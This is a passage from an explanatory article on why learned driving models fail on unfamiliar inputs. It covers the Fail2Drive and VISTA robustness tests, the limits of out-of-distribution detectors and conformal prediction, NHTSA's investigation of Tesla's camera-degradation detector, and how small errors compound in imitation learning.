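Kang and colleagues saw this pattern in both images and text, with several loss functions and types of network, and they propose a mechanism for it. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds some constants. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the few patterns of activity that training inputs tend to produce. An unfamiliar input produces activity that partly misses these patterns, so the signal shrinks a little at each layer. After enough layers, the output depends mostly on the added constants, which in a trained network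 combine to give roughly the best single guess for all inputs. When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, the signal in the later layers did shrink.

There were exceptions. Inputs deliberately altered to fool the network produced stronger activity than normal, and the outputs moved away from the constant. When the researchers added scattered specks of noise to photographs of faces, the outputs of a network that estimates age also moved away from the constant, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, a shortcut that the noise would have triggered.

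The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein's theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, while Kang's theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. Pixel values in camera images have a fixed range, so the drift towards a constant probably describes a model's response to them better, though Hein's own measurements show that its outputs can remain far from that constant. Hein's theorem matters more for a planner that receives distances and speeds as plain numbers, because those can go well beyond anything in the training data.

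Whether the drift makes a model safer depends on what the constant is. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action in a guessing game. Naming the right class out of ten earned 1 point, naming a wrong one earned −4, and declining to answer earned 0. Averaged over the training data, naming any particular class earned 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, compared with 0 for declining. As the pictures got noisier, the predictions approached these averages and the system declined more often, though nobody had trained it to recognise noise. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training.

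A driving model that copies people is more like the standard classifier. If it is trained with squared error, its constant output is the average of what the recorded drivers did, which on most roads would be to go roughly straight ahead at an ordinary speed. That is about the worst thing a car can do in front of an unfamiliar obstacle. Applying the results to driving is an inference, because Kang and colleagues didn't test it and list imitation learning among the cases still to study.

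Networks are unpredictable on unfamiliar inputs only in the sense that engineers can't work out from the training data and an ordinary test score what a particular network will do with a particular strange input. They have to try that input to find out. The same network will normally produce the same output for the same input, and some tendencies hold on average, such as the drift towards a constant.

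### A hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) tests how driving models handle unfamiliar situations. It contains 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average, in CARLA, a driving simulator that many research groups use for both training and testing. One route in each pair contains only situations from the standard simulator. The other has the same place and traffic but one unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Because everything else stays the same, any difference in the result comes from the change.

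The tests covered seven learned models, each controlling the simulated car. On average, their success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value, or about 15 percentage points. Three of the models already failed about half or more of the familiar routes. The table shows the other four and a planner that follows hand-written rules.

| Planner | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
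|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | true state of the scene | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The rule-based planner did far better than the rest, but the comparison is unfair because the planner got exact information about the scene from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle these scenarios. They use it to check that each route is solvable. Since its rules were extended for scenarios known in advance, its result is no evidence that hand-written rules cope with surprises.

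PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that also receives the true positions of objects, lost more performance than any of the models that had to work from sensors. Perception errors therefore can't fully explain the drop.

In one group of tests, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds until they disappear. The training scenarios contained only obstacles that a car could get past. Gerstenecker and colleagues score these tests with a number from 0 to 100 that combines success with general driving quality. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ did best, falling 26.7%, but it still didn't stop reliably. In one case it detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed.

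In an even harder test, a large wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. The scores of all four of the better models fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. TransFuser++ hit the wall too, although its lidar measures distance and a printed road has no depth.

According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, the models usually fall back on following the lane in new situations. This is consistent with a drift towards the average recorded action, but the tests don't show that the drift is the cause. TransFuser++ had detected the vehicle in its path, so at least that part of its output still varied with the input. The model may never have learned to connect a fully blocked road with stopping.

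### Cones, signs and long-legged animals

Some of the tests remove one cue at a time, like removing the warning sign in the braking example. In the standard simulator, a construction site in the lane has traffic cones and a large warning sign. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score dropped from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the normal sites and 0 on sites with the sign but no cones, where it drove on even though its input included the sign's exact position. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because a cone would normally stand there.

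Other shortcuts were less obvious. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 usually gave way to an emergency vehicle that crossed their path without priority, but they collided noticeably more often when an ordinary car did the same. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted better to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to detect animals with long, visible legs as pedestrians, and drew its detection box around the legs. When a group of people was walking along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. SimLingo can also describe the scene in words, and its descriptions often included following a car or a cyclist that didn't exist.

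How much the models' scores fell depended on the response the situation required. Where the right response was to slow down or stop for something that merely looked different, the four better models lost only 7.2% of their score on average, and stickers and snow on stop signs made no difference to three of them. They lost 33.6% where they had to steer around something unfamiliar, and 53.6% where they needed a kind of behaviour that was rare or absent in training, such as waiting at a blocked road. Slowing down for something ahead seems to carry over to new objects fairly well, but recognising that an unfamiliar situation calls for a different manoeuvre does not.

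Newer models score higher but still have a similar gap between familiar and changed routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected results for several of them in June 2026. The best learned model, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 95.0% of the familiar routes and 75.0% of the changed ones, a relative drop of 21.1%. The previous best result on the changed routes was 61.1%.

### Changing the season, the weather and the time of day

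The changes in Fail2Drive are mostly strange objects and events. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) varies five more ordinary factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. The simulator, VISTA, builds its images from recordings of real drives. A model steers and accelerates using these images, and succeeds if it keeps going for 200 steps without leaving its lane, hitting something or otherwise failing.

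When only one factor changed, moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night reduced success most consistently, by about 31% each on average. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and rain by about 7%. A few changes of season reduced it far more, including an 85% drop from autumn to spring, but that figure may reflect a lack of training data, since the autumn model was trained on a single recorded drive.

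The combined effect of several changes was not the sum of their separate effects. The separate losses from switching to urban roads and to night add up to about 62%, but the loss from both together was 28.6%, slightly less than from either alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see again. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together, however, reduced performance by 81%. An engineer who had tested each factor separately could have overestimated or underestimated the combined loss, and five factors already give many combinations to test.

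Network design made a large difference even with the same training data. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer compares patches of the image with each other. Both succeeded every time in the conditions they had trained on, but in unfamiliar conditions the convolutional network succeeded 40.4% of the time and the transformer 57.2%. This is another example of underspecification, except that the difference came from the architecture rather than the random seed. Giving the transformer the last 16 frames instead of one lowered its success rate in unfamiliar conditions to 49.2%.

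Pretrained visual features helped much more. Instead of raw pixels, the driving model receives the output of a large vision network already trained on a huge collection of images, and learns only how to drive from that. With features from BLIP-2, average success in unfamiliar conditions rose to 88.5%. With three factors changed at once, it was 89.8%, compared with 49.4% for the transformer without pretrained features.

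Adding BLIP-2 makes decisions much slower. The plain transformer took 16.8 milliseconds per decision, and the version with BLIP-2 took about 2,355 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Pretrained features from a smaller network, DINO, gave most of the benefit (84.0%) with a delay of roughly 40 milliseconds, so the delay is mostly a problem with BLIP-2 rather than with pretrained features in general.

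The averages also obscure a weak spot that would have been hard to predict. The BLIP-2 model succeeded every time on rural roads on dry summer days, but only 60.6% of the time on urban roads in the same season, weather and light. It did better on urban roads at night, at 84.8%. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural night driving to its training, its success on urban roads by day rose to 70.1%, which would also have been hard to predict.

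They also report that a model trained in winter snow succeeded 98% of the time when one factor changed, compared with 65% for a model trained on dry summer days. They recommend snow training where single changes are likely. I would be careful with this comparison because the two models were tested in different conditions. Changing one factor of a snowy day doesn't produce the same conditions as changing one factor of a dry summer day.

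### What the simulators leave out

Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and its standard scenarios reuse a small stock of objects. Pedestrians, for instance, appear only when they matter to the scenario. This makes shortcuts unusually reliable during training, so training in CARLA discourages them less than training on real streets would, where cones, signs and people appear in all sorts of arrangements. Companies that train on large amounts of real driving may well see smaller drops in performance.

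They argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary step towards robustness in the real world. This seems too strong, because a model trained on real streets could fail in CARLA only because the simulator's graphics differ from its training images. The paired routes are better evidence of how models fail than of how often a commercial car would fail.

VISTA has more realistic images, but its scenes are either day or night and either rural or urban, with no dusk or suburbs. Its test drives also last only 200 steps, which is less than seven seconds at 30 steps per second. If a model succeeds in 88.5% of these drives, and failure is equally likely in each one, it has about a one-in-three chance of lasting a full minute.

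## Can a model tell when it should not be trusted?

A model's outputs and internal activity often change on unfamiliar inputs, so engineers can build detectors that show, to some extent, when the model should not be trusted. But today's detectors tend to either miss many unfamiliar inputs or raise more false alarms than a car could act on. No detector that learns only from familiar inputs can reliably catch every kind of unfamiliar one.

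### What a confidence score means

A classifier's confidence, the largest of its class probabilities, is helpful only if it matches how often the model is right. Engineers call a model *calibrated* if, for every confidence level c,

P(the answer is right | the confidence is c) = c

so that nine in ten of its 90%-confident answers are right. Large networks tend to be overconfident after training, and the usual repair is simple. Engineers run the network on examples it hasn't trained on, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and divide all its class scores by whatever constant brings the two closest together.

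The repair makes confidence match accuracy only on average over those examples. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 test frames, of which 980 are clear and 20 are foggy. It gets 900 of the clear frames right and none of the foggy ones. The model is perfectly calibrated at 90%, because 900 of its 1,000 answers are right. But inside a fog bank every frame is foggy, so the model reports 90% confidence and is wrong every time.

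Training does not ensure that a network's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test images, accuracy fell by up to 56 percentage points, so a network would have had to lower its average confidence by as much to stay calibrated. Hein's theorem shows that the confidence of some networks instead rises towards 100% far enough from the training data.

### What the detectors measure

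An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags any that score above a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested the main kinds, mostly on photographs. They measured, among other things, how often a detector scored a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. A perfect detector would do this 100% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

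*Output confidence* is the simplest score, because the model already computes it, and low confidence triggers the alarm. Li and colleagues tested this score and some close variants on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of the familiar photographs, the detectors missed over 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Some familiar photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits, and the network's confidence is much the same as it is on something new. Confidence can also be high on unfamiliar pictures. On pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the classes, one network's confidence was indistinguishable from its confidence on familiar photographs.

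*Feature distance* uses the network's internal activity. Just before its last layer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers, z, called features. Engineers record the average list μ_c for each class c and measure how far a new image is from the nearest one:

D = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ describes how the features of familiar images vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where those images hardly differ. The method can fail because a network learns features for telling its own classes apart, and these may not distinguish those classes from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features fell among those of the cats, and the detector ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time.

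Even when the useful features exist, they are hard to pick out from the rest. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most relevant features, but they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those features. For one network, the features that worked best on one set of unfamiliar images worked worse than the full list of features on others.

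*Density models* learn how probable each input is under the training distribution and flag those with low probability. However, a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In a counterexample from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model is centred on 0. It flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, though the unfamiliar ones are mostly above 0, and it ranks an unfamiliar number as less probable than a familiar one 85.5% of the time. Moving the model's centre to −1,000 makes it a very poor description of the familiar data but raises that figure to 92.1%, because the model now ranks larger numbers as less probable.

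Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real images. As they deliberately worsened a density model's fit to ImageNet features, the model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

*Disagreement* among several models is another possible score. Engineers train an ensemble, a set of copies of one network that start from different random seeds, and raise an alarm when the copies give different answers. This seems to work up to a point. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers, two copies disagreed about twice as often on the unusual photographs as on the ordinary ones, but an alarm at every disagreement would still go off on a quarter of the ordinary ones.

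Copies can also agree and all be wrong, as they would in the braking example with the strong warning sign.

Li and colleagues add that disagreement becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because the data make the copies more alike while the unfamiliar inputs stay just as unfamiliar. They showed this with a related method that estimates the range of plausible weights in a network's last layer. In the braking example with equally strong cues, though, the copies would keep disagreeing about an obstacle without a sign, no matter how much more driving on the same roads they trained on.

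### A guarantee with a condition attached

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and comes with a guarantee. Engineers set aside n examples the model hasn't trained on and score each one, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and, for 95% coverage, use the score in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off.

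With 999 examples, the cut-off is the 950th lowest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right label is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the lowest 950, which puts the right label in the set. The argument works for any model, however bad. (A bad model just produces large sets, such as "pedestrian, cyclist or shadow", which may leave the planner little wiser.)

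The condition is *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. It fails when the data is collected in summer and the system is then used in winter, because all the snowy images come last. The 95% is also an average over all frames, so if 2% of them are foggy, the sets could leave out the right label on every foggy frame and still meet the guarantee.

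The same ranking can serve as an alarm. If the alarm goes off only when a new image ranks in the strangest 1%, it will give false alarms on at most 1% of familiar images, but it may still miss nearly all unfamiliar ones. Some variants correct for a shift in conditions by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions. This requires knowing how much more likely each kind of image has become, and it can't correct for fog if none of the old examples contain any.

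### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas can't repair these detectors. Confidence measures how unsure the model is among the labels it knows, and feature distance measures how unusual its internal activity is. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. That depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

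and the training data give information only about the bottom half.

They also tested the usual remedies. Adding feature distance to confidence helped on some sets of images but not on others. Adding an "anything else" class helped only with inputs that resembled the examples in that class. They trained one network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like skyscrapers.

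The bell curves show why this is hard to avoid. The detector centred on −1,000 works very well if the unfamiliar numbers lie around 2 and very badly if they lie around −2, and nothing in the familiar numbers indicates which is the case. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved more generally that no method that learns from familiar examples alone can approach the best achievable error for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, however many examples it gets. Detection becomes learnable under strong restrictions, for example if the two distributions never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is so large that its being finite helps little in practice.

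Engineers know that fog, low sun and dirty lenses exist, so they can collect examples of them for the "anything else" class without trying to cover every conceivable distribution. Li and colleagues accept that this can work when the examples represent what the system will meet, but they doubt that it covers driving in general, where the unfamiliar thing is different each time.

Another reply, from Guérin and colleagues, is that a monitor should try to catch the model's errors, whatever their cause, rather than unfamiliar inputs. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would have flagged Fail2Drive's stickered and snowy stop signs, with no benefit to the models that handled them normally. Hodge and colleagues describe the opposite case, a traffic sign that is in the training data but that the model failed to learn because of how its engineers had set up the training. They count this sign as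 out of distribution for the model too, but a detector that compares new images with the training images would not flag it.

If the aim is to catch errors, confidence looks somewhat better than in Li and colleagues' tests, which count an alarm on an ambiguous photograph of a familiar object as false. A car should be careful when its model has low confidence about whether something is a pedestrian or a shadow, even if the training data included thousands of both. Checking confidence still doesn't catch errors made with high confidence, such as those on the striped textures.

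Detection also improves with model size, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested a very large vision network trained on internet-scale data. They trained a simple classifier on the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. The classifier's ranking score on the hardest set was still more than 5 points short of perfect. Li and colleagues take that gap as the smallest possible for any detector that uses those features.

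Training a model to be less confident can also make it less accurate. Outlier exposure, a common technique, trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated pictures. It improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images. A car that uses a network trained this way may be less able to recognise a pedestrian through drizzle.

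### 360 alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a research paper can produce many false alarms in a car, because the detector checks so many frames. At ten frames a second, it checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar frames, that is 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average.

A less sensitive threshold reduces the alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. This trade-off is easy to calculate from the bell curves. The table uses the best possible detector for familiar scores centred on 0 and unfamiliar scores centred on 2.

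| False alarms, share of familiar frames | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar frames caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 64% |
| 1% | 360 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 4% |

The detector is even less useful because dangerous unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one occurs once in 100 hours of driving and lasts two seconds, or 20 frames. At the 1% threshold, the detector flags about 7 of those frames, along with 36,000 ordinary ones over the same 100 hours. Roughly one alarm in 5,000 is real. The detector would probably go off during the scene, but neither the car nor its driver could distinguish that alarm from the others.

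Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but much less than it would if frames were independent. With independent frames, three consecutive false alarms would happen about once in 28 hours, but a reflection that sets off the detector in one frame is likely to do so again a tenth of a second later. Waiting also uses up time. Conformal prediction can limit false alarms to one frame in 36,000, but it needs at least 35,999 set-aside frames, and successive frames from one drive hardly count as separate examples.

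On road scenes, the results depend heavily on the method. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues published in 2021, includes photographs of roads with animals, odd vehicles and other things for which the networks had no class. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, output confidence also flagged about 72% of the ordinary pixels, feature distance 87% and an ensemble 91%. A network trained to give low-confidence outputs for objects from other photographs flagged 15%, and by 2023 the best entries flagged about 5%. These rates are per pixel, so they don't convert directly into alarms per hour, but a car that braked for every flagged patch would still brake far too often.

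### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, has used a narrower detector on public roads for years. FSD steers and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

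The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), doubts that it works well enough. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, lists nine crashes. One killed a person and another injured one. It also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

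In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of the same kind. NHTSA found that in each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detector the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It did not say the update would have prevented those three, and by its analysis the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

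Every driver knows about glare and fog, and Tesla could collect as many examples of them as it liked, so they aren't the kind of surprise that is impossible in theory to detect. The difficulty is more likely to lie in the threshold, the training data or the timing of the warning. NHTSA asks Tesla about all three in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. For two versions of the detector, the agency wants the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data, the thresholds, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also wants to know how long each step takes, from when an obscured view appears to when the driver gets an alert.

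Those counts matter because the nine crashes are a sample of the detector's failures, so they can't show how good it is. There is usually no crash report when it gives a driver enough warning, or when it misses the fog and nothing happens. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that the agency thought could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more missed cases. The table above shows this trade-off. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency wants to know why and to see any safety testing. False alarms annoy drivers less without a chime, but a driver who is looking away may not notice a real warning.

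Regulators weigh the two kinds of error differently. On the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That suggests Tesla may have some room to accept more false alarms, although needless braking can still cause harm.

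Drivers also need to know that the system has limits. The letter quotes Tesla's public statement that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare", and a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks Tesla whether each statement implies more capability than the system has. Every learned model in Fail2Drive dropped in performance, so it is hard to see what evidence could support Tesla's first statement.

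### The argument for cameras alone

Musk argues that extra sensors make perception worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he wrote that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. In August 2025 he argued publicly that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention". Futurism quotes him asking "which one wins?" if they disagree with the cameras.

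In the Cruise bus crash, the lidar readings were correct and the software rejected them, so a second sensor doesn't help if the system relies on the wrong one. Ordinary automotive radar also has coarse resolution and can return echoes from harmless objects such as bridges and road signs, which cause false alarms.

But disagreement between sensors is also a warning, and a better one than most of the detectors above can give. Copies of a network that all use the same camera are likely to fail together when glare blinds it. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so sun glare doesn't affect it, and a radar echo from a car that the cameras can't see is direct evidence that the cameras are missing something. The system can slow down without deciding which sensor is right. Waymo takes this side of the argument. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that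 one of its executives called lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions".

Musk conceded to Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. The editor replied that it did. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the earlier evaluation. Reading the camera sensor more directly could plausibly help with glare, but it is less likely to help with thick fog or dust, where light from the car ahead may never reach the lens.

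In its July letter, the agency also asks for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of cameras. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches things cameras miss. The title suggests this, but the contents aren't public.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document and the effect of reducing false alarms. An engineering analysis can end with a recall, some other required action or no finding of a defect, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. NHTSA does not appear to have announced any of these outcomes by early December 2026.

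## Why do small errors grow instead of cancelling out?

A driving model's own steering can create unfamiliar inputs, as can outside conditions such as glare and fog. Once the model drifts to a position where human drivers seldom are, its next action is also more likely to be wrong.

### A van trained on good driving

Engineers have known about this problem since ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle, drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Its creator, Dean Pomerleau, first trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, after which it followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. He hoped to train it next on a person's driving, but warned in his paper *ALVINN* that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples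 of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake.

The later version did learn from a person. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the network trained while someone drove the van, with the camera image as input and the driver's steering as the target output. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the data contained no examples of steering back to it. When the network drove, it would sometimes stray from the middle and have no example of how to return.

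He solved this with software that shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 cm, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 m out of place. For each shifted image, the software also changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van back. Each frame gave 15 training examples, 14 of them showing the van in the wrong position. After about five minutes of training, with a person driving at 4 mph, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 mph, including on stretches of the road it hadn't trained on.

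The method works only if engineers can calculate the right correction for each altered image. That is easy for a sideways shift on an empty road, but much harder for a car that has pulled out too far at a busy junction.

### Counting the bad steps

Suppose a model makes T decisions during a drive. As long as it is in the kind of situation its human teacher would have been in, each decision has a chance e of being wrong. Call the first wrong decision a slip. In the worst case, the slip takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is bad too, so a slip at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting the slip itself. The chance of a slip at any particular step is at most e, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

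e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving involves 600 decisions, so T = 600. If e is 0.00001, or one wrong decision in 100,000, the expected number of slips is 0.006, but the expected number of bad steps can be as high as 1.8, or 300 times as many. More than 99% of these minutes contain no slip. In the others, the slip can cause about 300 bad steps on average, or half a minute of driving.

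In the worst case, doubling the length of a drive leads to about four times as many bad steps, so two minutes of driving can have up to 7.2 bad steps. If a wrong decision had no after-effects, the number would only double.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a slightly looser version of this bound in 2010, with T²e in place of eT(T + 1)/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that growth with T² can't be avoided in general, because it happens in some problems. In one of their examples, a model predicts a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. During training its input is the correct previous output, but in use its input is its own previous prediction. If the outputs are zeros and ones, a single mistake can make all later digits wrong until a second mistake flips them back.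 For small e, the expected number of wrong digits is almost exactly eT(T + 1)/2.

Errors usually add up less than this in driving, because a driver can correct most slips. If each wrong decision leads to at most u bad steps before the car is back on course, the expected total is at most uTe. With u = 20, or two seconds, this comes to 0.12 bad steps in the one-minute drive instead of 1.8. However, e must now be the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, which can be much higher than its error rate on a human driver's data.

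### Three kinds of feedback

The bound treats each step as either good or bad, but a car can be slightly or badly out of position. Let x be the car's distance in centimetres from where it should be, and suppose the model adds 1 cm of new error at every step:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + 1

The number a describes feedback, meaning how the model's reaction changes the existing error at each step. If the model removes 5% of the error, a is 0.95. If it doesn't react to being off-centre, a is 1. If it reacts the wrong way, perhaps because the off-centre view resembles the start of a bend, a might be 1.05.

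The table gives the distance after 60 steps, or six seconds. The last column shows the typical distance (the standard deviation) if each new 1 cm error goes left or right at random.

| a | Errors all in one direction | Errors in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 cm | 3 cm |
| 1 | 60 cm | 8 cm |
| 1.05 | 354 cm | 58 cm |

Random errors partly cancel out, but with a = 1.05 they still leave the car more than half a metre off, because the feedback enlarges the early errors before later ones can offset them. The first 1 cm error alone grows to about 18 cm by the end.

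A model's errors are also unlikely to be random from one frame to the next. A model that steers slightly too far left in one frame will probably do so in the next, because the two frames look almost the same. The middle column is therefore often closer to the truth, and 354 cm is about the width of a traffic lane.

With a = 0.95, the distance never exceeds 20 cm. A fairly small difference in how the model reacts to being off-centre therefore determines whether the car wobbles slightly or leaves its lane. Recordings of good driving contain very little information about how to react, because good drivers are rarely far off-centre.

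### Two systems with identical demonstrations

Such growth can happen even in stable systems, not just in unstable ones like a pole balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Their main result concerns systems where any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic. It is also smooth, meaning that small changes in the situation lead to small, gradual changes in the action. The actions are continuous, like a steering angle that can take any value.

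Even so, in some problems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic imitator can make larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor proportional to 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 19 for 60 steps and 349 for 120. The growth stops only at a ceiling, which is lower for imitators that can react more sharply.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has two quantities, p and q, and two control actions, u and v. With one choice of numbers, the first system is

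next p = 1.2p + 0.3q + u
next q = −0.3p + 0.6q + v

and the second is

next p = −0.95p + 0.3q + u
next q = 0.6q + v

If nobody acts, p and q shrink towards zero in both systems. In the first system, p would grow by 20% a step on its own, but a positive p pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p back down.

In the relevant demonstrations, p starts at zero. Both experts keep it there by choosing u = −0.3q, which cancels the effect of q on p, and both leave v at zero. In both systems q shrinks by 40% a step, so the recordings are identical.

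An imitator that copies the experts also learns to choose u = −0.3q. In the first system, this removes the pull that kept p under control. Now suppose a small mistake moves p away from zero. The imitator will react by adding some multiple of p to its action, say kp, and the error will be multiplied at each step by

1.2 + k in the first system
−0.95 + k in the second

The error shrinks in the first system only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so the error grows in at least one of the systems whatever k is. The best compromise is k = −0.125, which makes the error grow by 7.5% a step in both. An error of 1 cm then becomes 77 cm after 60 steps.

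The experts know which system they are in. The first uses k = −1.2 and the second uses k = 0.95, which in each case removes the error in a single step. But p was always zero in these demonstrations, so neither expert ever had to correct an error.

The full construction also includes a function that is hard to learn exactly from a limited number of examples, so the imitator is sure to make the small initial mistake. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network to copy the expert in this system, its error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies (rules for choosing actions), because the system is stable enough to absorb them.

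### Conditions and escapes

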